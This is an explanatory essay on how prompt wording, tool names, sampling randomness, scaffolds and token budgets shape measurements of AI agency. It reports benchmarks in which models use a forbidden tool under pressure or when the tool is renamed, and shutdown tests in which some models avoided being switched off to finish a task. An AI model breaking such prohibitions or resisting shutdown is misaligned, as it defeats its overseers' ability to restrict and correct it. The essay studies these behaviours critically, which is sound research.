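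In one condition, the model receives only the task. In the other, it receives the task and then up to twelve messages pressing it to finish. These messages grow more intense, come from increasingly senior people, and mention things like deadlines, money, or the model's own replacement. The table gives the scores for five of the twelve models and the average for all twelve. The last column is from a further experiment, in which the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name.

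| Model | Task only | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of twelve models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Pressure more than doubled the average, but this does not isolate the effect of stating a goal more strongly. The messages also introduce authority, threats and rewards, and they give the model more chances to break the rule, since a run without pressure ends after at most 12 turns and a run with all the messages can last 156. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, over 90 per cent of the forbidden calls came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages themselves do matter.

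The score measures how a model weighs a goal against a prohibition. It changes under pressure, which shows that this weighing depends on how hard someone insists. A high score doesn't simply mean more agency. Breaking a rule to pursue a task is a kind of goal-directedness, but a model that never uses the forbidden tool may be respecting the rule or may have just stopped trying. GPT-4o, for instance, declared the task abandoned at about half of the pressure levels.

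### The names of tools

In one scenario from the same benchmark, Sehwag and colleagues changed the forbidden tool's name from *force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access* to *enable_direct_log_access_mode*, but kept its function and the warning about its consequences the same. Across the benchmark, this kind of renaming raised o4-mini's rate of harmful choices from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose by less than one point, but it was already near 78 per cent, so the small rise is weak evidence that the model ignores labels.

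Sehwag and colleagues call the problem shallow alignment because they think the models avoid tools with alarming names instead of working out what the tools do. A name can be evidence, since whoever chose it presumably had a reason, and people are also more willing to press a button marked "direct mode" than one marked "force". But the models didn't need to rely on the name, because the instructions had already named the tool and forbidden it. When asked directly whether they were allowed to use such tools, the models said no in over 99 per cent of cases on average. They could evidently state the rule, but their correct answers to a separate question don't show whether they took it into account while working on the task.

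Labels can also distort an indicator that looks closer to agency. Sehwag and colleagues measure persistence by counting how often a model tries the permitted tool before it turns to the forbidden one. With harmless tool names, the average fell from 2.9 attempts to 2.1. This average only covers runs in which a model eventually broke the rule, and renaming added many such runs. The two averages therefore describe different sets of scenarios, which may explain some of the drop, so the drop does not necessarily show that renaming a tool made the models less persistent.

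### Which instruction takes priority

When two instructions conflict and the prompt doesn't rank them, a model has to guess which takes priority. An evaluator may mistake that guess for the model's own preference. The clearest measurements of this effect come from a test of whether models allow themselves to be switched off.

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, devised the test. A model works through a series of maths problems and requests each new one with a command. Partway through, it learns that the next request will shut it down. Some models avoided the shutdown, and many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the internal workings of models, then varied the instructions in its own version of the test. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results for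 Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version:

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Explicit statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

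OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each. Even 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The team accepts that some resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment.

The scoring counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model complied a moment later. Some episodes failed because the model stopped calling tools, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. The third version of the prompt therefore stated which instruction took precedence and also told the model to keep requesting problems. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may thus reflect clearer instructions on how to comply rather than a greater tendency to comply.

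Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions didn't always stop models from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the published study by Schlatter and colleagues, which tested thirteen models and counted a model as resisting only if it managed to answer further questions. Without an instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0 per cent of runs and o3 in 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent after the prompt clarified that shutdown came before the current task, and fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt placed shutdown above any other instruction.

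The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the team's own wording. Prompts written for the same purpose produced different rates, so exact phrasing mattered as well as the priority of the instructions.

### Self-preservation or finishing the task

The team concluded that the test has too many confounding factors to show self-preservation. The models resisted when shutdown would have interrupted a task the user had set, and complied when the prompt resolved the conflict or when no task remained. The threat of permanent replacement made no difference. The team does not rule out a mild preference for survival, but considers this environment too noisy to detect one. Thorstad, who is also sceptical, points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most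 of the resistance to clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

A commenter on the post objected that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a system that reasons well about its goals will tend to resist shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for itself. This is usually called instrumental convergence. The commenter thought the model had probably reasoned this way in the original test, and that the clarified prompt only showed that explicit instructions currently outweigh such reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction in advance for every unwanted step that a system might find useful.

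A member of the team replied by distinguishing two cases. In the narrow case, a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the particular task it has just been given. In the general case, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself in any context. The results fit the narrow case together with ordinary instruction-following, and the team member saw no need to assume more. The team member and the commenter really disagreed about risk. The team member was much less worried about goals that come from the prompt, because a prompt can also contain constraints that take priority over the goal. The commenter replied that a system that concluded in every new session that shutdown would hinder it would be about as risky as one with a permanent drive to preserve itself.

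The dispute matters less for assessing agency than it seems, because both sides accept that the models were trying to finish the maths task. Dung's account does not require a wish to survive, and a model that avoided shutdown to submit its answers would already show some sensitivity to instrumental value.

The version with the late shutdown provides some further support. It resembles the animal experiments with devalued rewards. Once there was nothing left to finish, avoiding shutdown no longer helped with the task, and the models stopped doing it. A fixed habit of resisting shutdown messages would probably have persisted. However, moving the message to the end also made the episode look less like a trick, which may also explain the change.

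### Signs that the situation is a test

Another commenter objected that the advance instruction hadn't been especially ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz who had agreed to give up their pen if asked would hand it over. The team replied that an escape-room player who is told that taking the key will end the game may well assume the warning is part of the puzzle. They suggested that a model given easy sums and then a sudden shutdown notice may treat the notice the same way.

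Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. In 33 per cent of the non-compliant episodes without an advance instruction, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the advance instruction, there were far fewer non-compliant episodes, and the share was 89 per cent. Non-compliance accompanied by this suspicion therefore became less common, falling from about 31 per cent of all episodes to 14 per cent. None of these figures covers the reasoning in compliant episodes, so they can't show whether suspicion made the model less likely to comply.

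In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) varied such cues using GPT-OSS-20B, the model Arghal and colleagues studied in their grids. They presented each problem in two versions, one written like an exam, with a formal heading and a request to show the working, and the other like a casual message from a user who only wanted the answer.

On maths problems, the exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters. The model got one more answer right out of 50 at the medium reasoning setting and six more at the high setting, differences that chance could easily explain. In another set, warning the model that someone would review its reasoning lengthened that reasoning by more than 1,000 characters. The model got one fewer answer right out of 24 at the medium setting and two more at the high setting. On code repair tasks, the exam wording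 at the high setting made the model better at following the required answer format, but no better at passing the checks on the repair itself.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that evaluation framing mainly changes style. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model believing it is being tested. The exam prompts asked for visible steps and the casual ones asked for a bare answer, so the longer reasoning may just be the model following those instructions. A cleaner comparison would keep the output instructions the same and change only who the prompt says will see the result. The study also covers only one fairly small model, with 19 to 50 runs in each condition, and none of the tasks required the model to act over many steps.

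The finding still matters for anyone who treats written plans as an agency indicator. A prompt that resembles an exam could make a model write out more steps, and so appear to plan more, without improving its results. Evaluators can guard against this by checking whether the plan changes the model's later actions.

Another comparison affected more than the length of answers. Ahmed and colleagues told the model either that they valued caution or that they valued confident, concise answers. Saying they valued caution halved the number of confident wrong answers, from eight to four. With so few cases, the result is fragile. If it holds, wording can change the kinds of mistakes a system makes even when it hardly changes the number.

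### What survives rewording

A measurement can be useless as an absolute figure and still put systems in the right order. One can see why by writing the score of model *m* with wording *w* as

*score*(*m*, *w*) = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*w*) + *c*(*m*, *w*)

Here *a* is the model's typical level, *b* is the effect the wording has on every model, and *c* is the wording's additional effect on this model. When an evaluator compares two models under the same wording, *b* cancels out. The wording changes which model ranks higher only if the difference in *c* is larger than the difference in *a* and in the opposite direction.

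*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example, though it tests whether an AI assistant supports its user's agency rather than whether the assistant is itself an agent. An assistant can support the user's agency by, for instance, asking what they really need or leaving important decisions to them. A later check on nine models from 2026 used 600 of the benchmark's questions with four system prompts: an empty one, one asking for a helpful assistant, one asking the model to support the user's autonomy, and one asking it to follow requests directly without unnecessary questions.

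Every model scored highest with the autonomy prompt and lowest with the direct one. The gap ranged from 6.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that some of this gap comes from instruction-following, because the autonomy prompt names three of the behaviours the benchmark scores. The two Claude models took the top two places with all four prompts, always at least 21.4 points ahead of the rest. The order of the other models was less stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GLM-5.1 by 44.2 to 41.6 with no system prompt, but GLM-5.1 led by 39.6 to 35.5 with the direct prompt.

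Prompt wording also affected some behaviours much more than others. The gap between the autonomy and direct prompts averaged 30 points for leaving important decisions to the user, but under 3 points for correcting false information. A single overall figure for prompt sensitivity would hide this difference.

PropensityBench shows a similar pattern for renaming. When the tools received harmless names, the average rate of harmful choices rose by 17 points, but the order of the twelve models stayed much the same. The rank correlation between the two sets of results, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.93. Adding pressure changed the order more, with a correlation of about 0.64, mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash went from the third-lowest rate with the task alone to the second-highest under full pressure.

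Stable rankings help a buyer who wants the more cautious of two products. They help less with questions about agency, because many of these depend on a system's own level rather than its rank. The 2025 AI Agent Index includes a product if it meets certain thresholds, and someone who asks whether a system sets its own subgoals wants to know if it does so at all. If a change in prompt wording moves an indicator from 7 to 84 per cent, knowing that another model would have moved by the same amount does little to answer such questions.

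### A weak disposition, a conditional one, or a bad test

An agency indicator may change with the wording of a prompt for several reasons. The system may have a weak disposition that small influences can overturn. It may have a firm disposition that applies only under certain conditions, as when a careful driver speeds on the way to a hospital. Or the test may be measuring something other than a disposition. Repeating the test with different wording can distinguish these explanations only if the evaluator chooses the wording for that purpose.

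The best approach is to vary the phrasing separately from the facts that ought to matter. Suppose three models book travel, and the evaluator records how often each checks the total cost before paying. The user has a spending limit in half of the tasks and no limit in the other half. The evaluator phrases each kind of task in two ways, with and without the word "budget".

| | Limit, "budget" | Limit, other words | No limit, "budget" | No limit, other words |
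|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 35% | 40% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 96% | 94% | 5% | 3% |
| Model 3 | 92% | 10% | 88% | 6% |

Model 1 seems to have a weak disposition to check the cost. Both the limit and the phrasing make some difference, and none of the rates is near 0 or 100 per cent. Model 2 has a firm disposition to check the cost when there is a limit, but an average over all four columns would hide this by giving a rate of about 50 per cent. Model 3's results vary with the word "budget" but not with the limit. Perhaps the grader only searches the output for that word, in which case the test is bad. But if a person reads the transcripts and finds that the model did check the cost in the first and third columns only, the test is sound, and the model's disposition to check the cost depends on that word.

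This design extends Harding and Sharadin's check on whether a model is trying. Other evidence can help where the pattern is unclear. An evaluator can test for a weak disposition by raising the pressure in steps, since a weak disposition should give way at low pressure. In PropensityBench, when GPT-4o used a forbidden tool, it did so at an average pressure level of 5.8 out of 12, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at 1.1, so GPT-4o's restraint seems to have been stronger. If the disposition is conditional, the evaluator should be able to name the condition and then predict the behaviour in new scenarios. An evaluator who suspects a bad test should score the same transcripts in a second way and run a different test of the same property.

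By these standards, the renamed tools come closest to model 3 with sound scoring, because the software recorded the tool calls correctly and the models' restraint depended partly on what the tools were called. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in the shutdown test looks mostly conditional, since it complied fully once its instructions no longer conflicted. But the test was also flawed, because it allowed confusion about how to comply and suspicion that the notice was part of a puzzle. The weaker effect of Palisade's prompts shows that phrasing mattered too.

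Hua and colleagues used 12 phrasings with the same meaning, but they tested knowledge and skill rather than behaviour. The Google DeepMind team tested behaviour and changed the meaning of the instructions, but relied mainly on one phrasing for each version. Combining these methods, by testing a dozen phrasings of each shutdown instruction with the scoring unchanged, would show how much of the jump from 7 to 84 per cent is due to the instruction's meaning and how much to its wording.

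## How sampling settings, repeated runs and scaffolds change the result

An evaluator who runs the same test twice with the same wording may get different results. Some of the difference comes from random token sampling, and some from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which affects the output even when the evaluator has turned random sampling off. The scaffold and the limit on how long a system may work can change a score far more than either.

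### How one word leads to a different plan

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task. The task was to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that a program could loop directly over the pages of a long list. The temperature was zero, so the runs should have been identical, but they diverged after 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

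A model computes the probabilities for each token from all the text before it, so every probability after token 94 differed slightly between the two runs. In the first run, the model then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while in the second it searched a whole directory. The searches returned different text, which the scaffold added to the prompt, so the model was working from different information from then on. In the first run it put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second it looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

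One pair of runs doesn't prove that the word at token 94 decided the outcome, since the first run might still have succeeded after that point. Measuring how much the word mattered would require restarting the model many times from each version of the sentence and comparing the success rates. Early splits are normal. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming, the median pair of runs split at token 5 at the temperature its developers suggest and at token 56 at temperature zero.

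In the Django case, the transcripts show that the model tried to make the same change in both runs but followed a different plan in each. An evaluator who saw only that one run passed and the other failed might wrongly suspect the unstable goals that worry Perrier and Bennett.

### Why a temperature of zero does not fix the output

Even when the software always takes the most probable token, it calculates the probabilities from long sums. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

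Such errors change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, so the output was "know". In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent, so the output was "have".

A model may answer the same question differently at busy and quiet hours because a server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests the batch contains. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Researchers often blame the graphics processor, the chip that runs most language models, because its many parallel parts may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking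 Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, since a processor gives exactly the same answer when it repeats the same matrix multiplication. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also notes that a server is predictable for a given batch, but a user can't predict the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the problem in SGLang, a program for running language models, and adds that reusing stored calculations contributes to it.

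Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model. Evaluators who run a model themselves can make this change, but those who test a commercial model on the provider's servers depend on the provider to make it.

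Even with the batch problem fixed, results can differ between machines. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at a temperature of zero on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers varied by thousands of tokens. The two models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points on the same problems, probably because longer answers give near-ties between possible next tokens more chances to occur. When the calculations used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the reasoning model's accuracy didn't vary on this test.

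Language models that grade other models' answers can also vary between runs, so a grader could pass a transcript one day and fail it the next. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists these graders among the tools built on the assumption that a temperature of zero gives repeatable output.

### Sixty thousand runs of one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these factors affect a benchmark score. They ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures per model. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The third model, Devstral-2, was larger, and its developer had also trained it for programming. One scaffold, nano-agent, was a minimal program that the researchers wrote themselves. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and the developers of DeepSWE-preview had used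 it to train their model.

Most published scores come from a single pass through the benchmark. Across ten passes with identical settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation.

A standard formula turns the spread into a number of runs. If each system's score has a standard deviation σ from run to run, and the true difference between two systems is δ, then each system needs about

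*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a σ of 1.5 points, this comes to 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1. A developer who announces a gain of 2 points after running each version once has very little evidence for it.

Temperature can also change the average score. The table gives each model's mean score over ten runs at the temperature its developers suggest (1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and at zero.

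| | nano-agent, suggested temperature | nano-agent, zero | R2E-Gym, suggested temperature | R2E-Gym, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 20.4% | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 63.8% | 34.9% | 35.4% |

DeepSWE-preview lost about a third of its score on nano-agent when the temperature fell to zero, and even more on R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2's score barely changed, but its temperature also changed much less. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, a model would pick the first more than 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 73 per cent at 1.0. The table therefore doesn't show that Devstral-2's score would stay stable if the temperature changed a lot.

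At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's results still vary from run to run, and the model performs much worse than at its default setting. Zero is therefore not a neutral setting that removes luck for this model, although evaluators sometimes treat it as one.

OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Verified and concluded that it no longer measures coding ability well, because some of its tests reject correct repairs and leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The finding that results vary between runs still holds, because it compares a system with itself. A faulty test applies the same rule to all ten runs, so a system can pass one and fail another only if it did something different. The exact size of the variation is less certain, because faulty tests hide variation when they reject every repair and inflate it when they accept one correct repair but reject another.

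### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two statistics show how consistent a system is on each task, which its average score does not reveal. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If a system has made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

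pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

If a system solves a task in 4 of 10 runs, pass@1 and pass^1 are both 0.40. The 10 runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs fail in 15 of these pairs, so pass@2, the estimated chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is 1 − 15/45, or 0.67. Both runs succeed in 6 pairs, so pass^2, the estimated chance that both attempts succeed, is 6/45, or 0.13.

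Pass@*k* is the better guide to capacity, because it counts tasks a system completes at least once in *k* attempts, while pass^*k* is the better guide to a stable disposition, because it counts only those the system completes every time. Pass@*k* can overstate capacity where a guess can succeed. Someone who guesses ten times at a question with four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once, and Harding and Sharadin, who require reliable success, would not call that a capability. A lucky guess is much less likely in software repair.

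On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks with one attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once (pass@5) and 15.5 per cent every time (pass^5). The difference means that five attempts would typically include both successes and failures on 37.4 per cent of tasks. If the model either always or never solved each task, both five-attempt figures would be 34.4 per cent. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, pass@5 would be about 88 per cent and pass^5 about 0.5 per cent. The actual results fall between these extremes because the model solves some tasks reliably and many only occasionally.

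Devstral-2 was more consistent than DeepSWE-preview. On nano-agent, it scored 63.5 per cent with one attempt, 76.2 per cent on pass@5 (at least one of five attempts succeeds) and 49.1 per cent on pass^5 (all five succeed). Dividing pass^5 by the single-attempt score gives the chance that, after one success, four more attempts at the same task would all succeed, which is about 77 per cent for Devstral-2 and 45 per cent for DeepSWE-preview.

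The same formulas work for agency indicators if *c* counts the runs in which a behaviour occurred. If Larch, the invented travel-booking model, makes a plan unasked in 4 of 10 runs of the same task, it has clearly shown that it can, but its pass^2 is only 0.13, so a user can't count on it to do so. For rare misconduct, the chance of at least one occurrence usually matters more. A system that conceals an error in 1 per cent of runs has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred runs.

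A system can have a low pass^*k* even when its underlying tendency is stable. A bent coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time has a stable bias, though each toss is unpredictable. To find out whether a system's tendency changes over time or between settings, an evaluator has to compare rates from separate batches of runs.

Scores on a task sometimes vary between runs because of a problem with the test. In its example guidelines for eliciting what a model can do, METR (2024) treats very uneven results on one task as a warning sign. If six runs score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the task may have two reasonable interpretations, the software may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn most of the marks.

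### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

Changing the scaffold can have a much larger effect than any of these differences. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. This makes it useful for assessing agency, because most benchmarks state the goal in the prompt, although the player still only discovers a goal that the game's designer chose.

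In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations, as Codex does. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

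| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize gives one score for each combination, so small differences within a column may be noise. But run-to-run variation of the size Bjarnason and colleagues found could not produce gaps this large.

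Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That made the new model look nearly thirteen times as good, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits it published the same comparison without mentioning the harness.

OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes two obstacles in the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol used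 about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an effect in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

Whether the adapter reveals Astra's agency or adds to it depends on what the adapter supplies. Unlike an added instruction to plan, it gives the model back its own earlier reasoning. A chess player who couldn't remember the reasons for their earlier moves, and had only a list of those moves and a few notes, might play aimlessly, but that wouldn't prove they can't follow a plan. On this view, the Standard harness hid much of the planning Astra can do.

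ARC Prize reasonably defends the Standard harness on the grounds that all models face the same conditions and each must choose what to write down. Choosing notes that will be useful fifty moves later is a form of long-term planning, and the adapter makes much of it unnecessary. ARC Prize expects a future system with fully general intelligence to manage without help. It now publishes results for both harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines.

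In its notes in the Standard harness, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans, a behavior the score doesn't measure. In a third harness, where it could run its own code, the model wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Building a tool for later use is good evidence of sensitivity to instrumental value, as long as the harness's instructions didn't ask for such tools. ARC Prize attributes the results in this third harness to the model and its tools together.

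### The model or the whole system

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on a benchmark. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, use this example to show that the scores alone aren't enough to tell what has won. If both models ran in the same scaffold, the result compares the models in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold built to suit it, the result compares two complete systems, and the better scaffold may explain the higher score. The paper compares the first case to an engine on a test bench and the second to a car on a race track, where a fast lap doesn't prove that the car has the best engine. A third kind of study deliberately changes the conditions for one model or system to find out whether an earlier conclusion holds.

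They want evaluators to state what they are comparing, what they hold fixed and what they vary, whether the result covers one set of conditions or several, and which other results it can fairly be compared with. For Astra, the Standard harness supports a comparison between models, while the Provider Adapter is closer to a test of what OpenAI's customers could get.

Running two models on the same scaffold can still favour one of them. On nano-agent, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points. On R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview had trained, Devstral-2 led by only half a point, well within the noise. The two scaffolds therefore give different answers about which model is the better programmer, and no third scaffold would give the one true answer. Zhu and colleagues treat every comparison between models as conditional on the scaffold used.

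Small differences between scaffolds can also look like changes in the model's behaviour. One scaffold may repair a badly formatted tool call, while another rejects it. A provider's content filter may also block a request before it reaches the model. If the evaluator records only the final result, the model may seem to have failed or given up, even though it may have tried to act or never received the request.

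Whether to assess the model or the whole product for agency depends on who needs the answer. A company about to connect a product to its payment system needs to know about the product, including its scaffold, permissions and default settings. Autonomy and efficacy, in Dung's sense, are largely properties of that combination anyway. Someone asking whether the model has goals of its own, as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* does, should put the same model in several scaffolds and look for behaviour that persists. If the model makes plans in all of them, including ones that never mention planning, it is reasonable to attribute the tendency to plan to the model.

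### How long the system may keep working

Every test of an agent also has a budget, usually a maximum number of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. In AISI's own set of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8 per cent only after using more than 10 million tokens. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

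Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens needed to solve a task grows roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which people most often cite as evidence of planning. For the best current models, AISI's estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon in hacking rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

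Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so the token budget affects how fast models seem to be improving. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. AISI's earlier *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

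Extra tokens don't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suspects that a system gains most where it can check its own work, for example by running code, and gains little where feedback is weak or missing.

An ordinary benchmark records a failure both when a system runs out of budget and when it submits a wrong answer, but the difference matters a great deal for an assessment of agency. If the system was still testing new ideas when it reached the limit, the run does not show a lack of persistence, because the evaluator stopped it. If it submitted a wrong answer after using a tenth of its budget, the run is evidence about its persistence, or at least about when it treats a task as finished.

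The scaffold can also extend a run past the point where the model would have stopped. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI's technical paper, describes a procedure in which a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens. The model can build on its earlier answers, so a success on the fortieth submission may reflect real learning from mistakes, but the scaffold gave it the chance to submit again. The researchers also added a second model that ended the run after three or more consecutive answers with the same meaning, because a model might otherwise keep resubmitting much the same answer. Such repetition uses many tokens but isn't a sign of agency, because the model doesn't adapt its approach.

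### What elicitation guidance does to evidence of agency

To avoid underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities, METR's 2024 guidelines recommend using the best available scaffold, suitable tools, and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and "general agency". The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures on practice tasks into three groups: spurious failures, which are easy to fix and have little to do with the model's abilities; real failures, which have no obvious fix; and tradeoffs, where a fix helps with some tasks but causes trouble with others.

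The evaluator tries to reduce all three on the practice tasks. On the final test, real failures count against the model, but the evaluator removes every spurious one. They may correct the problem and run the task again, fix it by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. This makes sense for a risk assessment because a thief can fine-tune a stolen model too.

An assessor of agency would want to record many of the failures that METR calls spurious, such as doing half the task and suggesting that somebody else finish it, waiting for approval before going on, and giving up with plenty of the token budget left. A model that stops after every step to ask for permission has low autonomy by default, even if an engineer could easily train the habit away. Under METR's procedure, the score would not reflect this habit.

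METR classes other lapses of agency, such as forgetting the goal or getting distracted from it, as real failures. It treats abandoning an approach too early, or sticking with a hopeless one for too long, as a tradeoff that the evaluator may choose whether to correct. The final score therefore reflects some weaknesses in goal pursuit and not others, depending on how hard they are to fix. This criterion is sensible for estimating what a model could do after more work, but it is unrelated to any of the accounts of agency, which concern what the system is like at the time of evaluation.

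METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses, and when it wrote them it had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct. METR also warns on a companion page that the procedure can overestimate a model's capabilities if the evaluator mistakes real failures for spurious ones. This risk is greatest for traits related to agency. For example, a model may stop early because of a habit that a little training would remove, or because it can't tell that its solution is incomplete. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to try the training to tell them apart.

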